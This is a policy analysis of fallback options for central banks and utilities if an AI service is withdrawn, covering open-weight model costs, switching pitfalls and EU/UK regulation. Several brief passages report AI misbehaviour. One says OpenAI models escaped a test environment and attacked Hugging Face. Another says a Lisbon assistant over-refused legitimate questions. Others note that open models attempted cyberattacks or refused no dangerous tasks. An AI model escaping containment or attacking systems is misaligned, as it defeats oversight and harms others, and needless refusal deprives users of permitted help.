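A fallback built on open-weight models could probably do most of the work that central banks and utilities now give to AI, but it would be weaker at cyber defence. On the assumptions below, a reserve for the essential work of twenty institutions would cost about $100 million over five years. About a quarter of that would pay for machines and buildings, and most of the rest would pay for people to run the reserve and keep each institution ready to switch to it.

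### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score on a general index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

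Ergo's score matches Claude Fable 5's. A foreign bank that lost Fable 5 when Anthropic withdrew it in June can now download a model that does about as well on this index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but a stored model falls further behind every day.

Other measurements give different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 sets of tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests or accidentally train it on the questions, so private tests probably better indicate how well a model will handle a bank's own work.

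The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had tested slightly older models, put the gap at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

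In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and found it well below the best closed models on cyber tasks, though better than earlier open-weight ones (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about halfway on average, while the best American models got almost nine-tenths of the way. The assessment was preliminary and used few tests, and nobody was defending the simulated network. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which a bank's security team could not do, so the gap in everyday use may be smaller.

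Open-weight models can still help defenders. In July, OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Why a general gap says little about one task

An average lag of three months can affect some tasks much more than others. At a central bank, it can be harmless for staff who summarise reports, because a model from 2025 may already have done that well enough, but serious for the cyber defence team.

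The indexes also leave out much of what an operator needs. A grid company may care most that a model fills in a form the same way every time, responds within ten seconds and flags missing data. Two models with equal scores can differ on all of these, or one can be better at mathematics and the other at Portuguese.

A domestic fallback is most promising for routine work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, including back-office work. Many AI tools at central banks and utilities do this kind of work.

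### A test in Portugal

The Portuguese government has an online assistant, supplied by a large technology company, that answers questions about more than 2,300 public services. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) describe a competing assistant they built at the University of Lisbon that runs on local machines.

When someone asks how to register a birth, the Lisbon system searches a stored copy of the government's web pages. The model first checks whether the question concerns public services, and declines to answer if it doesn't. If it does, the model receives up to three relevant pages and writes an answer from them.

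The researchers tested open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The best was Gervásio 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with extra training in Portuguese. They asked the models 146 questions, each in a short and a wordy version. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 5 by how closely it matched a reference answer.

| System | Short questions | Wordy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with page search | 4.14 | 3.97 |
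| The government's commercial assistant | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B without page search | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Gervásio 8B with page search | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The local system and the commercial one performed about equally well. Page search raised the large model's score by about 0.6 points on short questions, so a fallback that is cut off from the data can lose much of its value even if the model works perfectly. The 8-billion-parameter model performed clearly worse.

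The scoring may favour the local system, because Llama 3.3, the model on which Gervásio 70B is based, judged the answers. The local system was also too cautious, rejecting 6 per cent of the questions it should have answered. Finding answers on known web pages is a fairly easy job for AI, so the result is weak evidence of how well a local system would review software for flaws or plan repairs to a power grid.

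The hardware was modest, a single machine with ten Nvidia L40 accelerators. With one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model, the machine served 100 simultaneous users but failed with 500. With two copies, it handled 500, but one user in twenty waited about 89 seconds or more for 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. That delay might be tolerable for someone asking about a passport, but not for a control room during a storm. Branco and colleagues call the system affordable but don't give a price. At an assumed $8,000 each, the ten accelerators would cost $80,000.

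### Sizing a reserve for a large model

The model's memory needs determine the smallest possible installation. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same number as Kimi K3, according to *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026). At half a byte per parameter, its weights take 1.4 terabytes, which would fill about ten 141-gigabyte accelerators. Hyperstack, a company that rents out accelerators, measured the published Kimi K3 files at 1.56 terabytes, which raises the minimum to twelve.

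The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends two servers of this type, which normally have sixteen accelerators in total. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot itself recommends groups of at least 64. Spreading the weights over more accelerators leaves more memory for each user's text, so the group can serve many people at once.

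Suppose a group of 64 accelerators produces 20,000 tokens a second, and a country's essential work needs 60,000 tokens a second at its busiest moment, enough for 2,000 simultaneous answers at 30 tokens a second each. The country needs three groups, or 192 accelerators. A second full site, in case the first fails, brings the total to 384. At $40,000 each, the accelerators cost about $15 million.

Published figures support the price. Woodward and Rogoyski's $3–5 billion for 100,000 accelerators works out at $30,000–50,000 each, or $12–19 million for 384.

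The assumed speed is probably low. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports more than 2,000 "TPGS" on newer accelerators but does not define the term. If it means tokens per accelerator per second, a group of 64 accelerators could produce about 128,000 tokens a second, and one group at each site would be enough. But vLLM's engineers had tuned the system for high output, and a bank's long documents might slow it a lot.

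Demand could also be higher because the fallback model may use more tokens for the same work. Kimi K3 does a lot of reasoning before it answers, and 송 describes K3.1 Pro as slower and wordier than Claude Opus 5.5. If the fallback uses twice as many tokens as the usual model, the country needs 120,000 tokens a second and 768 accelerators, at a cost of $31 million. An institution should therefore run real tasks on the fallback model and count the tokens, instead of relying on its current usage.

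Renting would be much cheaper if the machines were available when needed. Runpod's *Deploying Kimi K3 in 4 bit on a single 8xB300 pod* lists eight newer accelerators at $71.92 an hour, and puts the time to download and start the model at about an hour. At that rate, 192 accelerators would cost about $580,000 for two weeks. Renting 384 all year would cost $30 million, about twice the purchase price. But as with other shared spare capacity, too many institutions may want the rented machines on the same day.

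### Power, buildings and staff

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that 100,000 accelerators need 130–180 megawatts, or 1.3–1.8 kilowatts each. The 384 accelerators would therefore need 0.5–0.7 megawatts across both sites. If they ran at full power all year, their electricity would cost about $600,000 at an assumed 12 cents a kilowatt-hour.

Woodward and Rogoyski also say that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs nearly $40 billion, or about $40 million per megawatt. At that rate, the whole reserve, including buildings and cooling, would cost $20–28 million. Two small sites might cost more per megawatt without economies of scale, though using spare space in an existing data centre would reduce the cost.

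Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people. Two such posts need ten, and another ten people would test models, manage security and help institutions. At $150,000 each, these twenty people cost $3 million a year. Each institution also has to keep its own software, data and employees ready to switch to the fallback. No published figure covers this, so the table uses an assumed $500,000 a year for each of twenty institutions.

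### A much smaller model

A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 35 gigabytes of memory at half a byte per parameter, so it fits on one accelerator. A single institution could put a machine like Lisbon's at each of two sites. The twenty L40s would cost $160,000, and servers and space might bring the total to $400,000.

| Cost | Large model: 384 accelerators, twenty institutions | Small model: 20 accelerators, one institution |
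|---|---|---|
| Machines, buildings and cooling | $24 million | $0.4 million |
| Operating staff, per year | $3 million | $0.9 million (six people) |
| Electricity, per year | $0.6 million | $0.01 million |
| Repairs, software and security, per year (assumed) | $2.4 million | $0.04 million |
| Preparing institutions, per year (assumed) | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Total over five years | About $104 million | About $8 million |

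The small system is cheap mainly because it can start at a small scale. At best, Lisbon's machine produced about 830 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter model. Meeting the same national demand of 60,000 tokens a second at each of two sites would take 144 such machines, whose 1,440 accelerators would cost about $11.5 million. That is close to the low estimate for the large model.

Kimi K3 and Gervásio 70B need similar amounts of calculation for each token, because Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters at a time, according to Hyperstack, while Gervásio 70B uses all 70 billion. Better software would probably greatly reduce the number of machines needed. The 8-billion-parameter model was more than six times faster in the Lisbon test, which would cut the cost of the accelerators to about $2 million, but its answers were much worse.

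A water company with a few dozen users should consider a small model first, but a country with heavy demand may save little by choosing a weaker model.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic machines for running AI in government and critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The $104 million total falls within that range, but this is weak confirmation because they describe their figures as orders of magnitude and show no calculation. They also allow tens of millions a year for testing models and training specialists, which is more than the table's entire staff budget and, if they are right, means people would cost far more than machines.

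This reserve costs about $21 million a year, compared with $60 million for the one in the earlier break-even example. If it avoided the same $350 million loss, it would break even with one interruption about every seventeen years, rather than every six.

### What breaks when the model changes

Much of the software built around an AI model is specific to that model. Suppose a bank's fraud tool sends each payment, along with a page of instructions, to a closed model. The model can query the bank's database for the customer's history, and the tool holds the payment if the model scores its risk above 80. Now suppose the bank has to switch the tool to Kimi K3.

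The instructions may be the first problem, because staff have usually adjusted them over months to correct the old model's habits, and the new model has different ones. Kimi K3 also needs its input in an unusual form. For many open models, software inserts the user's text into a standard template, but for Kimi K3 a program assembles the input, so older software may not work with it.

Requests for data can fail too. vLLM's engineers occasionally saw Kimi K3 write a request that the software running it could not read, so no request reached the database. The fault was intermittent, and simple tests on the same system passed. In the bank's case, the model might judge a payment without seeing the customer's history. vLLM advises users to test the model on their own work and to retry when a request comes back empty.

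The tool may also cut Kimi K3 off while it is still reasoning, before it gives a score, if the limit on answer length is one that suited the old model. According to vLLM, poor test results for Kimi K3 are more often due to cut-off answers than wrong ones.

The new model can overload staff even when its answers are complete. If the bank processes 100,000 payments a day and the old model flagged 0.5 per cent, staff had 500 to check. If the new model gives slightly higher scores and flags 1 per cent, they have 1,000. A team that can check 600 a day leaves 400 customers waiting on the first day, and the backlog grows until someone raises the threshold.

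Many document search systems find relevant pages with a second AI model that turns text into lists of numbers. If the usual supplier also provides that model, losing the supplier stops the search too, and the bank must process all its documents again with a replacement. The Lisbon team avoided this by running its search model locally.

A bank that runs its own model also has to filter dangerous requests and watch for misuse itself, which the supplier of a closed service may have done for it. Staff habits are slowest to change. People learn where a model tends to go wrong and check those places. The Lisbon system mostly failed by refusing to answer, which is easy to notice, while a model that invents plausible answers needs closer checking.

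### Why an untested fallback is weak evidence

An institution with a contract, a stored model and a room full of accelerators has the parts of a fallback, but they may not work together. Suppose a switch to the fallback depends on five things: the machines, the model, the data connection, the safety checks and the staff. If each has a 90 per cent chance of working the first time, independently of the others, the switch has only a 59 per cent chance of working the first time.

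A short test will probably miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, a test of 100 requests has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The institution would need about 3,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The requests should also come from real work, since Kimi K3's data-request fault did not appear in simple tests.

The first Lisbon set-up passed with 100 users but failed with 500, so a successful trial in one department would have been misleading. A national reserve needs a test in which all the institutions switch to it on the same day.

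Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular tests of switching security-critical work to open-weight models run domestically. An institution can prepare by sending copies of real requests to the fallback and comparing its answers with the usual model's, without acting on the fallback's answers. The institution also needs to run on the fallback alone for a while to find out whether staff can cope with it.

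### The drawbacks of an open-weight fallback

A reserve used for two weeks every six years is idle more than 99 per cent of the time, while its accelerators lose value as faster ones come out. The government could reduce the waste by using the reserve for less urgent work, such as a public-service assistant, and stopping that work in an emergency. This would also keep the machines tested and the staff in practice. But the agency that runs the assistant would then need its own fallback, even if only a telephone line.

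Upgrading the model may not require new machines. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as Kimi K3, so a reserve built for one should have enough memory for the other, though a larger successor might not fit.

Anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's safeguards, and some models have weak ones already. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or potentially dangerous biology tasks it received. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American assessment, and Moonshot warns that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are unclear. An operator should therefore put the limits outside the model, for example by giving it access only to the data it needs and requiring a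 person to approve any action on the grid.

A model's origins and what it learned in training are also hard to establish fully. Keeping the machine disconnected stops the model from sending data abroad, but its developer could still have trained it to give bad advice in rare situations. No such hidden behaviour is known in Kimi K3. Testing can reduce this worry but not remove it, because nobody can try every possible request. Moonshot is also suspected of training Kimi K3 partly on the answers of American models, which could give Washington a reason to act against it.

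The American limits on Chinese open-weight models under discussion in July would leave stored copies working, but they could stop American companies from hosting the models or supporting the software around them. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a dependent country's usual service and its fallback might then both be subject to US government decisions.

The licence can also restrict how the reserve operates. According to Thunder Compute's *Kimi K3*, institutions may use the model internally, but a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to it. A state-owned company that runs the reserve and charges banks for it might need such an agreement, so the government should settle the terms before an emergency.

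A country can reduce several of these risks by storing and testing two models from different countries. Amazon's Ergo would be an obvious choice to pair with Kimi K3.1 Pro, though by Raschka's measure Ergo is about three months further behind.

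## What can operators and regulators do without new national capacity?

Most operators could get through the loss of an AI service with a second supplier, older software, trained staff and drills, all of which they already use to handle other failures. Financial regulators in the EU and Britain already require banks to plan for losing a technology supplier. However, the first suppliers these regulators chose to oversee directly were cloud and technology companies, not specialist AI developers such as Anthropic, and no European regulator can overrule an American export order.

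### Preparing to lose an AI service

An operator should start with its functions, such as releasing payments or scheduling power plants, and list every AI tool that each function uses. A list that starts from contracts can miss tools that were added in a software upgrade. For each tool, the operator needs to know who developed the model, which cloud runs it and which governments have power over those companies, because tools from different vendors may share all three.

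The next step is to decide how long each function can go without its AI tool. International standards call for the most important payment systems, including those that central banks run, to get critical systems running again within two hours of a disruption and to finish settlement by the end of the day. An AI tool that can hold payments in such a system therefore needs a bypass. If staff take 50 minutes to notice a fault and 30 to decide what to do, they have 40 minutes left to switch to it.

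The operator also has to decide how long the fallback must last. Staff can work double shifts for a weekend, but not for the 19 days most customers waited for Fable 5 to return, or the many months Amazon's repairs took in the Gulf.

A second supplier helps only if it keeps working when the first one stops. Suppose a European operator normally uses Claude on Amazon's cloud:

| Second service | What could stop both |
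|---|---|
| Claude on Google's cloud | Anthropic withdraws the model |
| An OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud | A US order covers both developers |
| A Mistral model that a French company runs in France | The operator loses its internet connection |
| An open-weight model on the operator's own machines | A fire or power failure at the operator's site |

Shared clouds are a more immediate problem than shared chips, because installed chips keep working after a ban. The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* reports a Treasury finding that two-thirds of British firms rely on the same four clouds, so two different AI vendors may well run on the same cloud.

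The second supplier also needs enough capacity. A bank might send it 5 per cent of its work to keep the connection tested. If the first supplier failed, the second would have to handle twenty times as much, so the bank should reserve capacity in advance or plan to move only its essential work.

Older software is often the cheapest fallback because the operator already owns it, but someone has to maintain it. A bank's fraud rules from 2023, for example, will miss tricks that criminals have adopted since. The bank can run last month's payments through the old rules, see which frauds they miss and update the rules to catch them. It should also check that its other systems still produce data in the form the old software needs.

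Staff have to be able to use that software and make the decisions the AI tool normally makes, and they lose these skills without practice. One shift a month without the tool is about 5 per cent of their working time. Output falls by less than that, because staff still do the work, only more slowly.

Pendleton and colleagues base their remedies on established ways of safely introducing new technology into critical systems. They direct these remedies at American federal and state governments, companies and non-governmental bodies, and think the current surge of investment in AI can pay for them. Their warning that delay makes safeguards more expensive applies well to keeping old software as a fallback. An operator can do this cheaply while it still has experienced staff, but once it has deleted the software and lost the staff, it has to start again.

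### Screening payments without AI

Suppose a bank's payment system handles 10 million payments a day. An AI tool sends 0.1 per cent of them, or 10,000, to human reviewers. Each reviewer can check 100 a day, so the bank needs 100 reviewers. When the AI service stops, the bank switches to its older, less precise rules, which send 0.5 per cent, or 50,000, so it needs 500 reviewers.

Suppose also that 2,000 of the day's payments are fraudulent, with an average loss of €500. The AI tool picks out 1,600 of them and the older rules pick out 1,400. If the bank raises the threshold so that the older rules send reviewers only the 10,000 most suspicious payments, the rules pick out 800 of the frauds. For simplicity, suppose reviewers recognise every fraud they check.

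| What the bank does | Reviewers needed | Fraud losses per day | Genuine payments held overnight, first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the AI tool as normal | 100 | €200,000 | None |
| Uses the older rules and checks every flagged payment | 500 | €300,000 | None |
| Raises the threshold and accepts more fraud | 100 | €600,000 | None |
| Holds flagged payments until someone can check them | 100 | €300,000 | 39,400 |

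Raising the threshold costs €300,000 a day more than checking every flagged payment. Holding the unchecked payments avoids that loss, but only 600 of the 40,000 are fraudulent, so the bank delays about 66 genuine payments for each fraud it stops. Holding also does not work for instant payments, which euro area banks must complete within ten seconds.

The backlog grows by 40,000 payments a day, reaching 120,000 after three days. When the AI service returns, new cases again take up all the reviewers' normal hours, so they have to clear the backlog in overtime. If each of the 100 reviewers checks 20 extra cases a day, this takes 60 days, during which customers could still face disruption.

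The bank could hire 400 more full-time reviewers. At €50,000 each, they would cost €20 million a year and save €300,000 per day of outage compared with raising the threshold. They would pay for themselves only if outages totalled at least 67 days a year.

Training 400 employees from other departments is much cheaper. Four days of training and practice a year, at €250 per employee per day, cost €400,000. Taking them away from their usual jobs during an outage costs another €100,000 a day, which leaves the bank a net saving of €200,000 a day. The training therefore breaks even at two days of outage a year.

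The bank would probably combine these choices. If the largest tenth of the flagged payments, 5,000 in all, accounts for half the money at risk, the 100 regular reviewers can cover that half on the first day and still check 5,000 other payments. The bank could let the smallest payments through while the reserve is starting up.

A rehearsal can begin with a tenth of the payments. The older rules then send 5,000 cases to ten regular reviewers and 40 from the reserve. Paying the reserve costs €10,000 for the day. The AI tool can keep running in the background so that security staff can stop any serious fraud the older rules miss. If the rehearsal shows that reserve staff check only 60 cases a day, the bank needs 667 of them for a full outage rather than 400.

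Grid operators can rehearse in a similar way. They can prepare one day's power-plant schedule with the older software, time how long that takes, and compare the schedule's cost with that of the AI tool's schedule.

### What the EU requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers roughly 22,000 financial firms. The act, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), requires firms to keep a register of their contracts for information and communications technology, showing which ones support critical or important functions. Before signing such a contract, a firm has to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies on that supplier or a closely connected one. DORA does not cover central banks, so a central bank has to hold itself to similar standards.

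For critical functions, the firm also needs a tested exit plan that identifies alternatives and shows how it would move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house. This requirement should normally apply to an outside AI service that supports a critical function, even though DORA's rules on suppliers do not treat AI developers as a separate group.

DORA's rules on suppliers do not distinguish an ordinary failure from a government-ordered withdrawal. Exit plans must cover supplier failure, worsening quality and any material risk to the continuous use of the service, and the last of these is broad enough to include an export order. Contracts for critical functions must also set a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves elsewhere. But in June, such a clause in a European bank's contract would not have given Anthropic a licence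 to keep supplying Fable 5. A bank whose exit plan relies on a six-month transition may have no workable plan if a government orders its supplier to stop.

EU supervisors can also oversee critical suppliers directly. They used data from the firms' registers to choose the first group, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) puts the number at 19, including providers of cloud services, data centres, networks and financial technology. These categories don't include specialist AI developers, but supervisors must update the list every year and companies can ask to join it, so supervisors could add a developer without a new law.

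An overseer can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses the information or the inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months, which adds up to at most about half a per cent of its annual turnover. A supplier that declines to follow a recommendation does not face this penalty if it reports what it has done in response.

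A critical supplier based outside the EU must have a subsidiary in the EU for financial firms to keep using it. European supervisors can question and fine the subsidiary, though its parent may still control the models and the machines. Supervisors can inspect premises in the United States only if the company consents and the relevant American authority does not object.

### What Britain requires

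On 13 July 2026 Britain began overseeing its first critical third parties, the European or British companies through which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle supply cloud services. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* explains that oversight covers only the services that matter to the financial system as a whole, and that banks remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers.

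The Bank of England (2024) rules give each critical third party 12 months from designation to map the people, technology and other companies behind each important service. By then it must also have tested its incident management plan with a representative sample of the firms it supplies. The first exercises are therefore due by July 2027, and further ones at least every two years after that.

Suppliers also have to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each service and tell the firms that use it, which helps those firms plan their fallbacks. If a cloud company allows itself 24 hours to restore a service and a bank can manage without it for only four, the bank needs a fallback that lasts at least 20 hours. The supplier's own tests won't show whether the bank has one, because they mainly test whether the supplier can keep operating.

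Two other rules would be valuable for AI. Suppliers must assess and test changes before making them, which could reduce the risk that a model update makes a bank's tool worse without the bank noticing. The Bank of England's definition of disruption also includes a service that does not perform as intended, so a model's bad answers could count as an incident even if they arrive promptly.

British rules require a critical third party to prepare for the end of an important service "for any reason", including how to transfer it in an orderly way and return customers' data. Like DORA, they do not treat a legally ordered withdrawal separately. The wording covers an export order, but the June order did not allow time for an orderly transfer. Regulators could address this gap by asking suppliers and banks to test how they would cope if a service stopped on a Friday evening, with no transition, and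 stayed off for a month.

None of the first four companies was a specialist AI developer. In January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Treasury replied that firms already have to manage technology risks, including those from AI. After the July announcement, Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, said the time might come to designate specific AI firms too, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #5* (2026).

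The Treasury has a reasonable case for waiting. The regime covers suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and there is little evidence yet that losing one AI developer would do so. But the process is slow. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) dates the Bank of England's monitoring of cloud providers to 2018, eight years before oversight began. If AI takes over critical work within two or three years, regulators will need to start collecting the evidence now.

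The present rules may reach AI developers indirectly. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models, and if one of them became essential to an important Amazon service, Anthropic would count as a key part of Amazon's supply chain. Amazon would then have to take reasonable steps to make sure Anthropic cooperated and gave regulators the information they needed. This rule would not help a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic.

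### A rule for electricity

A reliability standard called EOP-008 requires North American grid operators to prepare for losing their main control centre. The backup must take over within two hours and cannot depend on the main centre. Operators must test the arrangement every year, and each test must include at least two continuous hours of running on the backup.

The standard predates generative AI and concerns the loss of control-centre functions, so losing a single AI planning tool would not necessarily trigger it. However, it covers how soon a backup must start, whether it is independent and whether it works, all of which matter for an AI fallback too. A regulator could apply the same approach to AI tools that schedule plants or approve outages. The test would have to last longer than two hours to show whether staff could manage without an AI tool for several weeks.

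EOP-008 gives the regulator no power over the AI supplier. This matters little for a tool that runs on the utility's own server, but a utility that uses a remote service has to get information about the model and the cloud through its contract.

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026) makes 18 recommendations to the US government and Congress, following four meetings with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity. It recommends making the ability to keep operating a central aim of AI security policy. It also supports using more AI to defend industrial systems. That may be sensible, given how quickly attackers are adopting AI, but each new defensive tool is another service a utility may have to manage without.

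### Finding the dependencies that operators cannot see

Regulators can compare suppliers across many operators, which no operator can do alone. Suppose 20 banks send their supervisor a list of their fraud tools. The banks use eight vendors, and no vendor supplies more than four banks. The supervisor then asks the vendors which models they use and finds that six of the eight, supplying 16 banks, rely on the same developer. Each bank may have a sensible plan to switch vendors, but an outage at that developer could make all 16 plans fail at once.

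Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund recommends this kind of mapping across the whole financial system. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026), he also advises central banks to set minimum resilience standards for key providers and to plan for outages that hit many institutions together, including those caused by technical faults, cyberattacks and geopolitical events.

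The first step would cost little in the EU, where firms already keep registers of their contracts. Supervisors would need to add fields for the underlying model and its developer, and vendors would have to report when either changes. A register that lists only the vendor would not reveal the problem in the example above.

Planning for simultaneous outages requires decisions that individual banks cannot make. A central bank can decide in advance how late it would keep the settlement system open, which payments banks should send first, and what collateral it would accept from a bank that runs short of cash. It would be too late to start discussing these questions on an afternoon when 16 banks are holding back payments.

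Minimum standards could lead banks to rely on the same few AI providers. Adrian warns against rules that in effect favour a few approved providers for this reason. Large developers can afford the lawyers and auditors that a strict standard requires, but smaller ones may leave the market. Regulators could reduce this risk by setting the standard for the bank's function instead of the model. A bank could then meet it with a second AI supplier, old software or a team of reviewers, and banks would be less likely to all choose the same fallback.

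### Has anyone rehearsed the loss of an AI service?

No published exercise appears to have tested how a bank or utility would manage if its AI service stopped, so there are no results on how quickly staff would notice, how much work they could do without the tool or how many mistakes they would make. Real failures offer some evidence, such as the South Korean disease agency's use of telephones and online forms after the Daejeon fire, but none involved staff replacing an AI tool.

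The exercises now under discussion focus on attacks. On 16 October 2026 Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, said that the G7 group of large economies planned tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through an imaginary emergency. *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that officials had not set a date. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the scenarios involve AI cyberattacks on banks. In Britain the Treasury Committee recommended stress tests for a different problem, market shocks caused by AI.

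American banks are working out how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating after a large attack, according to *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026). Parts of these plans would also help if a supplier withdrew its AI service. A withdrawal would leave a bank's own systems intact, so the bank would not have to find out which of them it could still trust, as it would after an attack. The main difficulty would be doing the work without the tool while many competitors had the same problem.

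*Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that hospitals, power companies and water companies should test whether people can take over from AI. In its example, hospitals use AI to sort alarms and flag abnormal results. If clinicians have not kept up their manual skills, an outage slows them down when patients most need a quick response. The post does not support this argument with test results, but the tests it proposes would provide them at modest cost.

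The G7 could add an AI withdrawal to its planned exercises without much trouble. A tabletop exercise would test whether officials know whom to call and who has the power to act, but banks would also need rehearsals with real staff and cases to find out whether 400 accountants and branch managers can review 40,000 suspicious payments.

### What a supervisor cannot do

A British or European supervisor can tell a bank to prepare for a supplier withdrawing its service, but it cannot keep the service running. Three of the four companies that Britain designated are incorporated in Luxembourg or Ireland, and all four have American parents, according to Information Matters. If the US government banned a service and the British government demanded that it continue, the supplier would probably obey the US government, because it has more to lose in the US.

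In July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited American restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

Supervisors can decide how strictly to apply their rules during an outage. The bank in the payments example might hold 39,400 genuine payments because it fears punishment for letting fraud through, even if its customers would be better off with the higher threshold. A supervisor could say in advance how far banks may raise their thresholds, for how long, and who pays for the extra fraud. It could also excuse banks from less urgent reporting so that trained staff can move to payment reviews.

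These measures help least where people and older software cannot replace the AI, as in cyber defence, or where an operator is too small to keep a trained reserve. Regulators should find out which operators are in this position before requiring every operator to pay for the same level of backup.

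## Can agreements or shared facilities replace national capacity?

Agreements and shared facilities can replace much of the backup that a small state would otherwise buy for itself, but each protects against different dangers. A US promise of access is useful after a fire or a general security scare, but weak in a dispute with the US. Shared European computers should keep running if the US orders access cut off, but they help only if the members own enough capacity for all of them to use at once. Keeping a copy of a country's systems abroad is most useful in a war at home.

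### Who counted as a trusted partner

Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms could use Mythos to look for flaws in their own software before the June 2026 directive. Anthropic said it had given access to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in the power, water, health care and communications sectors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

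Three days after the order, officials from G7 countries raised the idea of exempting "trusted partners" with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, at a summit dinner in France. These partners could be countries or companies. But the first exemptions, which Lutnick granted on 26 June, covered only American institutions and their foreign employees. A Dutch power company therefore could not use Mythos 5, even though a Dutch engineer at an exempt American power company could.

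Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if the supplier country breaks its word. The June exemptions offered foreign operators none of these. Lutnick listed the approved organisations in an annex to a private letter, and *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) noted that it was unclear which companies would be selected. Fortune (2026) reported that when Fable 5 returned, Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure its "alignment" with American interests. A foreign water company can't check in advance whether it meets a test like that.

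Published criteria would help operators avoid building essential services around models that are likely to be restricted. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could use an existing category for newly controlled technology to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. But governments can withdraw published rules quickly. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 gave 18 close allies preferential access to American AI technology, and the Trump administration rescinded it four months later, before its main obligations took effect.

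Being a trusted ally under US export law does not guarantee access either. In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the United Arab Emirates into its most trusted group of export partners, which can receive some sensitive goods without individual licences. Britain and Japan were already in that group in June, but the order against Anthropic's models still covered them.

Britain's access changed again in the autumn. In September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal helped Britain, but a bank can't plan around permission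 that changes twice in a few weeks.

### What a breakable promise is worth

In late June, India said the United States had pledged that Indian access to AI would continue, according to *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026), a report from a summit on AI supply chains. This is one government's account of an assurance, which is weaker than a signed agreement, and nothing has tested it yet.

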